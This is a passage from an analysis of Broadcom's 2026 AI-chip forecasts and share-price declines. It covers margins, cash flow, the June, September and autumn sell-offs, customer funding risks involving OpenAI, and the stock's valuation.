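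The target looks achievable but leaves little room for mistakes. If each extra dollar of AI sales continues to bring in 61 cents of gross profit, Broadcom's gross margin will fall to about 71% in fiscal 2027 and 67% in fiscal 2028. The company could then spend about $10 billion on research, sales and administration in fiscal 2028, compared with roughly $8.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and still reach its target. A price cut to keep Google from moving more work to MediaTek would make the target harder to reach, but another large rise in memory prices wouldn't necessarily do so, since Broadcom passes that cost on.

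Profitability has improved under standard accounting rules. Operating income rose from 44% of revenue in the first quarter to 54% in the third, because amortization and stock-based pay stayed at about $4 billion a quarter while sales grew. Net income rose from $7.3 billion to $13.1 billion over the same period. Cash has kept up too, with free cash flow of $13.7 billion in the third quarter. At the end of that quarter, customers owed Broadcom about 42 days' worth of sales, slightly less than the 44 days in May. Broadcom's help with financing had therefore not yet made unpaid bills grow faster than sales.

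### The fall in June

| Time in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| Just before the forecast of March 4 | About $318 |
| Close on June 3, before second-quarter results | $479.23 |
| Morning of June 4 | About $410 |
| After third-quarter results on September 2 | About $360 |
| Close on November 30 | $327.08 |
| Close on December 4 | $317.18 |

The March price is an estimate based on how much the shares had gained or lost since the start of the year. By June 3 the shares were up 38% for 2026 and the company was worth $2.27 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026), a Reuters report. The shares had gained 15% in the previous two weeks, after strong results from Marvell.

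Broadcom's shares were down 14% the next morning, according to Moadel (2026) in *Broadcom Sinks 14% on Soft AI Chip Outlook Despite Earnings Beat*. Richmond (2026), in *Live*, put the fall after the report at 12.59%, which would have cost shareholders about $285 billion.

The results showed that AI revenue had more than doubled in a year, and Broadcom expected it to triple in the next quarter. But analysts had hoped for slightly more than the $16 billion Broadcom forecast for that quarter, and investors were disappointed that Tan repeated the $100 billion forecast instead of raising it. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, said very high expectations had met "a market that wanted perfection".

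Sources disagree on whether Broadcom's total revenue of $22.19 billion met expectations. BNN Bloomberg reported a miss, while Futurum Research's *Broadcom Q2 FY 2026* (2026) put the average forecast at $22.13 billion, which would make the result a slight beat. The difference is too small to explain a fall of this size.

Other chip stocks also fell that day, after what Capelouto (2026) described in *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* as a historic rally. But they fell less than Broadcom, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, reached a record less than three weeks later. The June fall was therefore mainly specific to Broadcom.

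Broadcom reported $16.7 billion in September, above the $16 billion forecast, but by then investors were also worried about MediaTek's share of the TPU business.

### September and the autumn sell-off

Broadcom raised its 2027 forecast in September, something investors had wanted in June. The shares still fell about 1% in after-hours trading, Millward reported.

One likely reason is that the new number wasn't high enough. Investors who took Tan's June remark about doubling seriously already expected about $112 billion, and those who multiplied 10 gigawatts by $15 billion or $20 billion per gigawatt expected $150 billion or $200 billion. The 2028 forecast should have pleased them more, but it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI being able to pay. Broadcom also told investors on the same call that gross margin would fall again.

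The declines in November and December had more to do with the whole industry. The PHLX index fell by 12.25% on November 5, 10.73% on November 20 and 7.88% on November 24, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. It lost another 6.4% on December 4, leaving it about 36% below its June record.

Broadcom's shares fell more than 12% after Kuo's report on Google's TPU orders appeared on November 20, but the average chip stock lost almost as much that day. Investors may have worried that Google's cuts would spread to other suppliers, but a shift of orders from Broadcom to MediaTek doesn't obviously hurt the rest of the industry. Kuo's report therefore probably accounts for much less of Broadcom's loss than the headlines suggested.

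Broadcom's shares fell 7.8% on December 4, closing at $317.18, according to Hillerberg (2026) in *Options Defend Into the Print as Broadcom Drops 7.8% on the Week*. The fall came after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, a Broadcom customer, had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months before and almost 20% below its internal target.

OpenAI's two months of flat revenue are more relevant to the forecast than most market news. Its 2027 deployment is under contract, so the flat months are unlikely to change that year much. But OpenAI plans a much larger deployment in 2028, and raising the money for it will be harder if its revenue has stopped growing.

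### Why the shares fell while the forecasts rose

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn over many years, but the forecasts cover only fiscal 2027 and 2028. Since March, Broadcom has given investors more reason to expect high sales in those two years. It has also given them more reason to worry about later years, because it guarantees some of its customers' debts and its largest customers for the two forecast years depend on outside funding.

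At $317.18, the shares cost less than 11 times the $30 that Tan expects Broadcom to earn per share in fiscal 2028, down from 16 times on June 3. Investors usually pay considerably more for a company they expect to keep growing quickly. The lower price suggests that many either doubt the 2028 forecast or think profits will fall once customers have built the data centers they are now planning. Some of the decline also reflects a general loss of enthusiasm for AI stocks, which would have hurt Broadcom's shares whatever the company forecast.
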